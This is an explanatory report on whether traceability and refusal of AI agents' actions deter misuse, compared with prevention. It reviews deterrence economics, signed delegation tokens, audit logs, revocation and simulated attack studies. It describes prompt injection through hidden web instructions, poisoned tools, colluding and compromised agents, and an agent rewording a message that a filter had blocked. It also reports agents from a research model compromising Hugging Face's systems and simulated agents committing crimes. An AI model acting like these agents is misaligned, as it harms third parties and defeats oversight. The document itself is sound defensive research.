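# Does making AI agents' actions traceable and refusable deter misuse, compared with preventing it?

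## Preventing, tracing and refusing an action

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, querying databases, making payments and calling other programs. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Many of an agent's actions affect other people and systems that the operator does not own. For example, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, a research agent collects pages from a newspaper's website, and a coding agent proposes changes to software that volunteers maintain. The people affected did not train the agent and cannot read its instructions, so they need some protection that does not depend on the agent behaving well.

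One approach to misuse is to make harmful actions impossible, and another is to allow them but record who did them, so that others can prove the violation, punish it, withdraw the agent's authority or stop dealing with the agent. The same choice has existed in criminal law and accident law for centuries. It gained attention in computer science with a study by Weitzner and colleagues of leaks from systems such as medical records. According to *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), they proposed giving up the preventive approach to data privacy and detecting misuse instead.

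### One leaked customer file

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with an ordinary failure. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on someone's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Suppose the information was a customer's bank details.

Prevention means making a harmful action fail before it takes effect, whoever attempts it. For example, once the agent has opened a customer record, the company's mail server could block any message it sends to an outside address unless an employee has approved it. Nobody has to work out why the agent tried to send the message. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) explains that traditional computer security takes this approach and includes no procedure for accusing or punishing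 adversaries, because they cannot misbehave if the mechanism holds. But a rule can stop only what a machine can recognise. The server can check the address and the approval, but it cannot reliably tell whether a paragraph of friendly prose reveals something confidential.

An action is traceable if, after it is complete, others can use evidence they can check to link it to an agent and to whoever answers for it. Here the email arrives, and the investigation starts the next morning. In the scheme of Nian and colleagues, an investigator needs to recover the action itself, its context, whether it broke a stated rule, the chain of people and programs responsible, and some assurance that nobody has altered the record. One missing field can make the inquiry fail. If the log leaves out approvals, for example, nobody can determine from it whether the agent broke the approval rule, however many other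 events it contains. The log may also leave out part of the chain of responsibility. An employee may have given the task to one agent, which passed it to another, which picked a third-party tool. A log that holds only the tool's last call identifies what executed the action, but not the employee or the two agents.

Tracing an action does not by itself punish the offender. *Distributed Security* (2026) defines an accountable system by detection, attribution and punishment. A company that identifies the source of a leak and then does nothing has only the first two. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that in a simulated town of AI agents, signing every action without enforcing anything left crime unchanged.

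Refusability is the ability of other parties to reject an action, revoke an authority or stop dealing with a participant. Because the receiving parties control their own checks, those checks still work when the attacker is the operator, who could turn off the company's own mail filter.

Refusal can block an action before it does harm or exclude a participant after a violation. An outside mail provider might reject this one message because it carries no valid approval. Like prevention, that keeps the bank details from leaving. Exclusion means refusing all further dealings with a participant. If the database owner revokes the agent's login and other firms block its operator, the next leak becomes harder, but the current one is not undone. In the protocol that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested, an excluded party loses access to future content but keeps whatever it has already received. Exclusion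 also varies in severity. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists a probationary pool with few partners and closer scrutiny, removal for a fixed period, and permanent debarment.

Much disagreement about "refusable" agents comes from confusing rejection, where counterparties check each action before accepting it, with exclusion, where an agent is banned after misuse. Supporters who say that anyone can refuse a bad agent may be thinking of rejection, while critics who say that refusal comes too late are thinking of bans, and both are right about their own case. The confusion also makes evidence hard to interpret, because the same signed record can let each party reject an invalid action and provide proof for a later sanction. If misuse falls in such a system, the fall is not evidence of deterrence until someone has separated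 the actions that failed from those that nobody attempted.

### How consequences after the fact reduce harm

After the email has been sent, tracing and exclusion can still reduce further misuse or limit the damage. Deterrence is a fall in misuse because would-be misusers expect to lose more than they gain. Incapacitation is a fall in misuse because the misuser can no longer act, whether or not a threat influenced them. For example, an agent without a login to a database cannot leak data from it. Repair reduces the damage from misuse but not the amount of misuse. The company can use the record to identify which customer to warn, which account to close and who owes compensation.

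Deterrence and incapacitation are hard to tell apart because both reduce the number of offences. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, counts this among the serious flaws of American prison studies of the 1960s and 1970s, which compared states' crime rates with their punishments and could not distinguish offenders who were in prison from those who were deterred. Counting leaks before and after a ban has the same problem. A change in behaviour among operators who are not banned is a better sign of deterrence.

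A fall in misuse in one place may also reflect displacement, in which misuse moves to a different tool, identity or victim. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies criminology to recent AI incidents, treats displacement as the standard corollary of situational prevention, since blocking one route leads to new ones. Idowu and colleagues describe a form specific to software, in which a platform sanctions "Model A" and the developer returns with "Model A.1", which is one per cent different and has a clean reputation. In the trials of concentrated police patrols that Nagin reviews, however, crime did not move to neighbouring streets to any material extent, and in some trials it fell there too. These findings may not apply well to AI agents, because a burglar has to find another street, while an operator can register another agent at almost no cost.

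### Whom a penalty has to reach

A penalty can target the model that chose the action or the people behind it. A language model acts on its training and the text it is given. Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that a sanction may not change an agent's behaviour if it doesn't change the agent's instructions. The main offender in their town, whose profile called for conflict, kept offending through dozens of sanctions.

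Penalties can change how software behaves if they are part of its training. Idowu and colleagues report an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs that learn by trial and error reliably learned to keep prices high together. When the experimenters changed the learning rule to penalise prices above the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Only whoever trains the program can add such a penalty, though, so the customer whose bank details leaked cannot use it. Penalties in training can also backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

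Operators have money, contracts and reputations to lose, and they can rewrite an agent's instructions, narrow its permissions or switch it off. How the threat of a penalty affects them depends on whether they intend the misuse. An operator who tells an agent to sell customer data can weigh the sale price against the penalty. An operator whose agent leaks data by mistake gains only the money saved by skipping the approval step, so the threat has to outweigh that saving. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an unintended case from July 2026, when agents drawn from an internal OpenAI research model compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human planned or directed the attack, although humans had built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. A penalty could make people do those things more carefully, but it could not deter them from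 an attack they never planned.

A third person may not appear in the record at all. If a stranger hid instructions in a web page and the agent obeyed them, even a perfect trace would lead to the operator, who is also a victim. A signature shows who wrote a message but not whose instructions led to it.

### When misuse pays

Economists have a simple test of whether a threat is large enough. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as a choice like any other: a person commits it if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function. The expected utility is then

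p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is just money and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Write g for the gain over the best lawful alternative and F for the sanction, and misuse is deterred when

p × F > g.

A dishonest operator is punished only if someone notices the leak, someone reports it, an investigator proves who did it, and an authority imposes the sanction. The probability p is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given that the previous one succeeded. Suppose a dishonest operator can sell a customer file for $10,000 and faces a $50,000 penalty. The figures below are invented.

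| Situation | Noticed | Reported | Proven | Sanctioned | p | F | p × F | Does misuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.09 | $50,000 | $4,500 | Yes |
| Signed records make proof certain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.225 | $50,000 | $11,250 | No |
| Certain proof, but victims notice half as often | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1125 | $50,000 | $5,625 | Yes |
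| Certain proof, but the operator has only $20,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.225 | $20,000 | $4,500 | Yes |

Better records improve only one of the four factors, and p can never exceed the smallest of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made a rough calculation of this kind for their town and found that crime was still worth committing even when proof was near-certain, because victims reported only about one crime in three.

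An agent's speed makes misuse more attractive to its operator, because the agent can sell ten files before anyone reports the first. If each sale independently carries a 0.225 chance of a sanction, the chance of at least one sanction is 1 − 0.775¹⁰, or about 92 per cent. If the operator faces a single $50,000 penalty for all ten sales, the expected cost is about $46,000, against a gain of $100,000. Even near-certain punishment does not deter the operator here unless the penalty grows with the number of files.

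A person indifferent to risk responds only to the product p × F, so a state could spend less on detection and raise the penalty to match. Becker finds this the cheapest policy under that assumption, but it is limited by what offenders can pay. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, notes that parties without the assets to pay for the harm will engage in too many harmful acts. The policy's effect also depends on attitudes to risk. For a person who dislikes risk, a 20 per cent chance of losing $1,000 deters more than a 40 per cent chance of losing $500, although the average loss is $200 in both cases. Becker infers that if offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, they must like risk, at least over that range of punishments.

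Real offenders do seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's 2013 research review, says that the chance of being caught deters far more than even draconian punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little. Nagin gives the evidence in a later restatement. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. Young people in Florida did not detectably offend less on turning 18, when adult penalties began to apply. California's "three strikes" law did lower arrests by about 20 per cent among people with two strikes, but the added years in prison probably far outweighed the benefit. In a randomised experiment, by contrast, doubling patrols at crime hot spots cut calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. There is less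 research on the speed of punishment. Tom Tyler, in a review for the research firm NSI (2024), ranks it between likelihood and severity, while Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory.

Nagin notes that the evidence that certainty of punishment deters is almost entirely about the chance of being caught, rather than the chance of prosecution, conviction or sentence. Police deter mainly by being visible before anyone acts, and there is limited evidence that they deter by solving crimes afterwards. This matters for signed records because a tamper-proof log is more like better detective work than visible policing. A log might deter as visible police do if every operator knew that someone was reading it, but the policing studies do not establish that. They also concern people, who can be frightened, while a model may not be.

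### Rules before the act or liability after it

Even where deterrence is possible, it may be the worse choice. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors for choosing between making injurers pay after an accident and regulating their conduct beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Regulation in this sense covers more than prevention. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes blocking an act, punishing the act whether or not harm follows, and punishing only once harm has occurred. A fine for running an agent without the approval step punishes the act, so it works by deterrence even though it applies before any leak.

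Whoever knows more about a risk is better placed to judge it. A company knows which outside addresses belong to its accountant, whereas a regulator that banned all outgoing customer data would stop the payroll. Liability leaves the judgement with the company. But liability does little when the authority knows of a danger that operators have never heard of, because nobody takes precautions against an unknown risk. The authority should then step in early or, with less effort, warn the operators.

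Shavell gives an example of how ability to pay limits deterrence. A person gains 50 from an act that has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only when harm occurs deters that person only if they have at least 500 in assets, since a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A certain penalty for the act itself requires assets of only 50. The obvious worry is small operators with powerful agents, who can cause losses far greater than their assets. A penalty on the act can deter them, or a block can stop them, where the threat of a damages claim would not.

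The chance of escaping suit lowers p, the probability of punishment in Becker's condition. Shavell recommends fencing a reservoir when polluters are hard to catch. Fences are also cheap, and the cost of prevention is the fourth condition. A police officer in every passenger seat would prevent most bad driving but would be far too expensive. Supervising a software agent costs much less. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's actions before execution and keeping a tamper-evident record of them. The larger burden is deciding what to forbid and losing the legitimate work that a poorly designed rule blocks.

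Prevention, tracing and refusal can be combined. In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay.

Whether deterrence is enough also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, and a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can make an outsider forget a customer's leaked medical history. When the harm is reversible, an occasional undeterred offence requires a correction and some staff time, and a good record makes the correction easier. Otherwise, compensation is the only remedy, and exclusion starts only after the loss. If the tenth leak is bad enough, a threat that stops nine in ten may then be too weak, even though p × F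 exceeds g for most operators. Small permanent harms, such as a minute wasted on an unwanted message, do not justify the same caution. A delay can sometimes make an action reversible. If the mail server holds outgoing customer data for an hour, an employee who notices the mistake in time can cancel the message.

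## Agent identities, signed records and revocation between organisations

A company that runs every agent in a workflow can log, block or switch off any of them, but it can't do the same to a supplier's agents when its own start dealing with them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations share agreed rules, and where agents meet on open networks with no central authority. The less governance the agents have in common, the more an organisation has to rely on shared frameworks and public infrastructure instead of its own controls.

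### Shared systems outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes building these shared controls deliberately. It defines "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect the world. Most safety research instead aims to change the agent itself, for example through training. In road safety, traffic lights and speed cameras are infrastructure, while driver training changes the driver.

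The proposed infrastructure has three functions: attribution, interaction and response. Attribution starts with identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions. An agent identifier marks one running instance of an agent, because two instances of the same model can serve different users and behave differently. Certificates attach claims to an instance, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data.

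Interaction covers systems that operate while agents act. A service could route agent traffic through a separate channel and close that channel during an attack without locking out its human customers. An oversight layer flags a risky action so that a person or another program can reject it. Response covers incident reports and rollbacks, which void or undo an action. The proposal therefore includes prevention (oversight layers), refusal (turning away agents that lack a certificate) and repair (rollbacks) as well as tracing. These measures can conflict. If rollbacks are easy, developers have less reason to build good oversight, so Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay for rollbacks through insurance premiums or deductibles.

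They argue that attribution also discourages misuse. Anonymity lets one person create many false identities to distort an online vote, and it let one man defraud Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. If an agent's scam call carried the identity of the person controlling the agent, the victim would have someone to pursue.

Of the four steps that lead to a sanction (noticing, reporting, proof and punishment), attribution mainly helps with proof. The argument also rests on three premises:

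- The identity belongs to the person who controls the agent, and not to someone whose account that person stole.

- Someone with the power to impose a penalty can obtain the identity, and the misuser is within reach of that penalty.
- Enough counterparties insist on identification that going without it costs the misuser something.

Chan and colleagues support the argument with analogies, such as identity checks on ride-hailing drivers, and do not measure misuse with and without attribution.

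Certificates could work through reward instead of punishment. If counterparties prefer agents with certified safeguards, developers gain by adding them. But website certification is a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often made no checks, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

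### One task across three organisations

Suppose an employee of a retailer asks the retailer's agent to warn 200 customers about a faulty kettle. The agent passes the mailing to a marketing firm's agent, which submits the messages to an email delivery service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain as layers of authority, from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the outside service. Every layer requires more than a valid credential. The email service, for example, also has to check whether the employee's delegation covers this particular mailing.

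Digital signatures can carry that information along the chain. A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a protocol from the security company Helixar that uses signatures in this way. Applied to the kettle warning, it would work as follows:

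1. The retailer issues a token, a small file that contains an identifier for the employee, the purpose in plain words, the class of data involved, a session number and an expiry time. It can also list the permitted tools and limit the number of hand-offs. The retailer signs the token.
2. The retailer's agent adds an entry with its own identifier, the time and a summary of the action. A new signature covers this entry, the original signature and any earlier entries, so altering an old entry breaks every signature from there on.
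3. The marketing firm's agent checks the protocol version, the expiry time, the retailer's signature, the order of the entries, the signature on each entry, the number of hand-offs and the session number. It rejects the task if any check fails. Otherwise it adds its own entry and submits the messages.
4. The email service repeats the checks. It needs only the retailer's public key, the session number and the current time, so it does not have to contact the retailer.

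None of these checks compares the messages with the stated purpose. If the marketing firm's agent sent an advertisement under the same token, every signature would still be valid. The email service would need a separate rule to refuse the advertisement.

Suppose the warnings go out with customers' bank details in them. With the token, an investigator can prove that the retailer's key signed an authorisation for this employee, what its limits were, and that nobody without the key altered the entries. The investigator cannot prove who wrote each entry, because the issuer's key signs all of them in version 0.1 of the protocol. The marketing firm could therefore claim that the retailer wrote the entry that implicates it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version, but these would not expose a false summary. An agent acting on malicious text could record "sent recall notice" for a different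 kind of message, and the signature would still be genuine. The token does not contain the text of the messages, so the investigator would have to get it from the firms' own logs.

Few deployed agents provide even this much. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Dalugoda cites, only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation with several hand-offs. It also reports that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. A shared key can show which company a request came from, but not which of its agents sent it.

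### What a usable record contains

A token shows what an agent was authorised to do, but the investigator also needs a record of events to find out how the bank details got into the messages. Nian and colleagues divide what the investigator needs into five dimensions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

| Dimension | Question | A gap in the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a database query but not its terms or the data it returned |
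| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a first message that a filter blocked before the agent reworded it |
| Policy checkability | Did the action break a rule? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the marketing firm's agent but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can others trust the record? | The marketing firm can edit the log without leaving a trace |

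Logs vary in how well they resist tampering, and the weakest have no protection. An append-only log stops anyone from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. Signatures also let outsiders check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

Even with a complete log, a program can check whether an approval came before a message, but not whether the message gives away something confidential. A mail filter has the same limit. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules that a program can check.

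In its developers' tests, the checking program Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records are signed and hash-chained, but they identify only the program that acted and its session. They omit the full chain of delegation behind the action, which is what an investigator most needs when more than one organisation is involved.

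Public agent software falls far short of this standard. Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source projects with another of their tools and counted 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. This is only indirect evidence about record-keeping, because the findings are security weaknesses, not missing log fields. Nian and colleagues argue that software which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They used their own tools in all their experiments and did not fully audit any deployed system.

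*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested three protocols for communication between agents more directly, and all three did poorly. The researchers built 975 pairs of business tasks. In one version of each pair, a legitimate participant altered something it controlled, such as its advertised abilities or a result it returned. A language model then tried to name the culprit in the harmful runs, first from the records the protocol normally keeps and then from records with extra links. The score, Audit-F1, combines precision P (the share of accused agents that were guilty) and recall R (the share of guilty agents that the model accused) as 2PR/(P + R).

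| Protocol | Normal records | With added links |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP scored zero although it authenticates every participant. Its logs record identity checks and calls but do not connect a result to the agent that relied on it. BCS did better because a central coordinator tracks sessions and routes. The added links connected each participant's authority for its role, the actual recipient, the first agent to rely on the message, and the harm that followed.

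The 95.5 per cent is probably an upper limit for real companies, because Liu and colleagues ran every agent in one framework and could observe all of them. A retailer, a marketing firm and an email service would each hold only part of the trace, and whichever was at fault would have a reason to withhold its part.

The same experiments show the difference between proving who sent a message and proving that the sender had authority. On the finance tasks, Liu and colleagues added a guard that checked at each hand-off whether a message had authority for its proposed use. For instance, it could let an agent read a result as data but not treat it as an approval. The share of attacks that achieved their immediate aim fell from 86.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the share that went on to cause harm fell from 65.5 to 31.2 per cent. These reductions came from prevention by the receiving side and did not depend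 on punishment. The share of task pairs that ran to completion also fell, from about 99.8 to 95.1 per cent.

### Withdrawing authority from work under way

Suppose the retailer discovers the mistake at noon and revokes its agent's authority. By then the email service has accepted 120 messages and scheduled them for one o'clock. The marketing firm's agent has its own login to the service. Neither the queue nor the login depends on the retailer's agent any longer, so the messages still go out at one.

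*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that the usual ways of stopping an agent all leave this gap. Cancelling a task under A2A requests a stop but does not prove that the work has stopped. Ending the agent's process stops one program on one machine. Revoking a credential does not necessarily cover other credentials derived from it, or operations that a provider has already accepted. Shutting down everything downstream would go too far, because the marketing firm's agent may also be working for another client under separate authority.

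Zhu and Wang therefore define a completed cut-off for one source of authority at a time. In the kettle case, it would require the following:

- The retailer records the cut-off, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant.
- Every service that could carry out an action installs a fence, which is a check that refuses anything relying on the old grant from then on.
- Each service accounts for everything it accepted under the old grant before its fence was in place.
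- The services match each message sent between them with a receipt, because a task in transit appears in neither side's queue.
- Any work that continues moves explicitly to another valid source of authority.

The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If the email service does not answer, the result is indeterminate, however long the retailer waits. In a small set of scripted tests, a scheduled action still went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one run with a recorded cut-off but no fence. The action was rejected in both runs with a cut-off and a fence. A completed cut-off does not recall messages that customers have already received. The result also depends on cooperation, since a service that provides no evidence about its own state can never contribute to a positive result.

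A revocation notice may also fail to reach the systems that must enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice and gets an acknowledgement from the receiver. The receiver then stores the notice, every gateway (a checkpoint in front of a tool) enforces it, and no forbidden action takes effect during a set period. Many systems report success at one of the early stages.

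To test the difference, they set up eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed notices to four gateways. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, but its gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of 225 calls took effect after the revocation. The experimenters had assigned 112 calls to the disconnected gateways, so the proportion reflects the layout of the test and not how often such faults occur in practice.

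Another test used a live agent that could choose its next step after each result. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways denied all of them. When the notice did not reach the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. An agent whose calls are not refused keeps working at full speed, so a delay that would matter little with a human employee can cause significant damage.

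Short-lived tokens limit the damage even if the email service is never told of a revocation. Dalugoda's protocol relies on them and has no revocation registry. The service can verify a token offline, but it cannot learn from the token that it has been revoked. By default a token lasts 24 hours, so one issued in the morning could pass the checks until the next day if the session stayed open. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more, but a long task then needs new tokens repeatedly.

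Revocation stops an agent only once every gateway enforces it. An operator who plans misuse can exploit this delay by filling queues and delegating tasks before anyone reacts. Fences at the receiving services, which the operator cannot switch off, protect better against this.

### A simulated federation under attack

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) combined many of these parts and measured which attacks each one stopped. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for offices such as admissions and financial aid. Every organisation issued certificates to its own agents and gave its partners only the public key needed to check them. The attacks involved two of the organisations.

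The researchers tested 14 attacks, ranging from an outsider asking for a student's grades to a partner organisation ordering a change to someone else's records. They tried each attack in five wordings on five language models, three times each, and a panel of five models judged whether the defence had worked. They added the layers of defence one at a time.

| Layer added | What it checks | Share of attempts stopped, before and after | All attacks |
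|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | | 43% |
| Identity | The request carries a valid signature | Outsider without credentials: 20% to 100% | 49% |
| Trust | A recognised organisation issued the certificate, which is current and unrevoked | Stolen or forged certificate: 56% to 100%; compromised partner: 37% to 93%; expired certificate: 54% to 100%; certificate from the wrong organisation: 75% to 100% | 61% |
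| Attestation | The agent's model, tools and instructions match the approved versions | Swapped model: 0% to 100%; poisoned tool: 81% to 100%; altered instructions: 27% to 100% | 76% |
| Policy | Each database read or write obeys fixed rules | Repeated transaction: 15% to 75%; unauthorised change at another organisation: 16% to 71% | 84% |

With no defences, the models refused many requests, but not reliably. Two models never resisted instructions hidden in data, while another resisted them 93 per cent of the time. The checks in code gave nearly the same result whichever model ran the agent. They added about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92 per cent) as without them (91 per cent).

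The overall figures are less precise than they look. For three attacks, Nguyen and Husain inferred some values from how the checks work. On the other 11, the share stopped rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Even results for attacks that no layer targeted moved by 10 to 25 points, so small differences mean little. All the tests ran in one process on one machine, so no signature crossed a network. Attestation also relies on reports from the computer that runs the agent, and an attacker who controls that computer could falsify them.

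Three attacks often succeeded against all four layers. The defences stopped hidden instructions in 52 per cent of attempts, a compromised office agent in 67 per cent, and collusion in 32 per cent. In the collusion case, one request combined private data from two offices. A rule against this would also have blocked some legitimate tasks, so the system flagged the request in the log for someone to review.

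The fifth layer, the log, blocks nothing, and all of the measured improvement came from checks that refused a request or an action. The log could not have deterred anyone either, because the attackers were scripted prompts that faced no consequences. The simulation is therefore evidence that verified identity helps other parties reject bad requests, but it does not show whether the threat of being identified reduces misuse. The compromised partner is the only case that tests exclusion. Exclusion worked well there, but only because someone had already discovered the compromise and revoked the partner. Nguyen and Husain did not measure how long recovery from a compromise would take.

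Their log also has gaps that a guilty organisation could exploit. It shows whether entries have been edited, but not whether the latest ones have been deleted, and anyone with the organisation's signing key could write a different history that passes every check.

### Missing identities, copies and unclear intent

Identity systems cover only those who take part, and people with the most to hide have the most reason not to. An agent identifier is useless to a service that cannot recognise it, and no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs on their own computer. A service could refuse all agents without identifiers, but ordinary programs have no identifiers either, and Chan and colleagues note that a service dealing with both may struggle to tell them apart. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about agent infrastructure, warn that strict limits on access to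 payments could displace agents to less regulated financial systems such as cryptocurrencies.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have identification only for consequential acts, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials, just as people need it to open an account but not to pay in cash. An unidentified agent could still browse the web, but it would lose access to some of the things that make serious misuse possible. The requirement works by denying access, so it does not depend on the operator fearing punishment.

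An operator can run the same model in many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody can limit an identity to one instance without tying it to particular hardware. In the federation that Nguyen and Husain simulated, an agent's identifier comes from its public key, so two copies with the same secret key would count as one agent. Operators can also split an agent into different versions or merge several into one. Hadfield and colleagues want identity systems to track how agents descend from one another, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Revoking one instance's identifier doesn't stop the operator from starting another, so lasting exclusion has to apply to the operator, who may also be able to get a new identity easily.

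Even with a correct identity, the investigator still has to work out who was at fault. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, make responsibility depend on causal contribution and on what each party could have foreseen. They define the contribution of party p to a harm ω, after a sequence of events τ, as

κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ without p's decisions].

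Suppose the chance of the leak was 30 per cent given what everyone did, and would have been 5 per cent if the marketing firm had not switched off a content filter. The firm's contribution is then the difference, 0.25. Whether the firm is responsible also depends on whether a reasonable firm would have known that the filter mattered. A signature cannot prove what would have happened with the filter on, or what the firm knew or should have known. Hu and colleagues treat κ as a theoretical guide that investigators can only approximate, for instance by replaying events with one decision changed.

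The rule for assigning penalties affects whom they deter. If a penalty falls on whoever's key appears in the log, operators will sometimes be penalised for attacks they could not have foreseen, however careful they are. If it depends on whether the operator could have foreseen the attack, operators have a reason to take precautions, but each case takes longer to prove.

### Privacy and conditional disclosure

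Records that make misuse traceable also reduce anonymity for everyone else. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can endanger people whose private details become public, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. A leaked log of an agent's activity could also help attackers by showing which users are worth targeting and which websites the agent visits, so that they could plant malicious instructions on those sites. Nian and colleagues accept that full audit records can conflict with data protection law, which requires organisations to keep as little personal data as possible. They do not show which privacy measures would still leave the records good enough for an audit.

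The main reply is that an identity need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the operator's identity and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. In a more detailed version by Hadfield and colleagues, an operator registers with a third party and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" for the agent. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a stranger, but the registry can link it to a legal person. A counterparty may ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more information, such as what the agent has authority to do. A neutral party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after the agent has caused harm.

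Pairwise identifiers protect honest users but make tracing and refusal harder. In identity standards, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two companies cannot combine their records about one person. For the same reason, one company cannot recognise a misuser whom the other has already banned, unless the registry helps. Sanctions also depend on the registry having checked the operator's identity properly and answering when a victim asks. Each of these steps can fail, which makes punishment less likely.

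Hiding details in the records involves similar trade-offs. Nguyen and Husain's log stores only a fingerprint of the data in each action, so a reviewer can check the log without reading student records. But the reviewer can still see which organisations deal with each other, and needs the original data to learn what an action contained. In Dalugoda's protocol, a company can remove the employee's identity before passing on a token, but the retailer's signature will then fail verification.

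Much depends on who can ask for an operator's identity and what they have to show. Chan and colleagues leave both questions open. If a complaint is enough, a defrauded customer can find the operator quickly, but a company can also use a complaint to identify a whistleblower who operates an agent. Requiring a court order would better protect the whistleblower, but a customer who has lost $50 probably wouldn't seek one.

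## A simulated town of AI agents: refusing crimes or punishing them

Nguyen and Husain's simulated federation left open whether the threat of punishment reduces misuse. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by building a simulated town of ten AI agents and running it under different rules. In some versions, software refused crimes before they took effect. In others, it let crimes happen and punished the offender if someone reported the crime and could prove it. Refusal eliminated the crimes it covered. Punishment did not stop the main offender, although the other agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain.

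### How the town works

The town is modelled on a simulation by the company Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe ten agents with different roles who share a town for 15 days, use more than 120 tools and vote on proposals at a town hall. They ran the same ten roles on several language models. The agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes, and all ten survived. The agents running on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast all died within four days. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that they committed 180 crimes.

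Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok because it was the hardest case. Emergence AI had published its prompts, roles and logs but not the program that ran the world, so they wrote their own and recorded the assumptions they used to fill the gaps. xAI had retired the original model, so they used a non-reasoning version of the later Grok 4.20. Their town is smaller than the original, with 39 tools, and runs last two or three game days.

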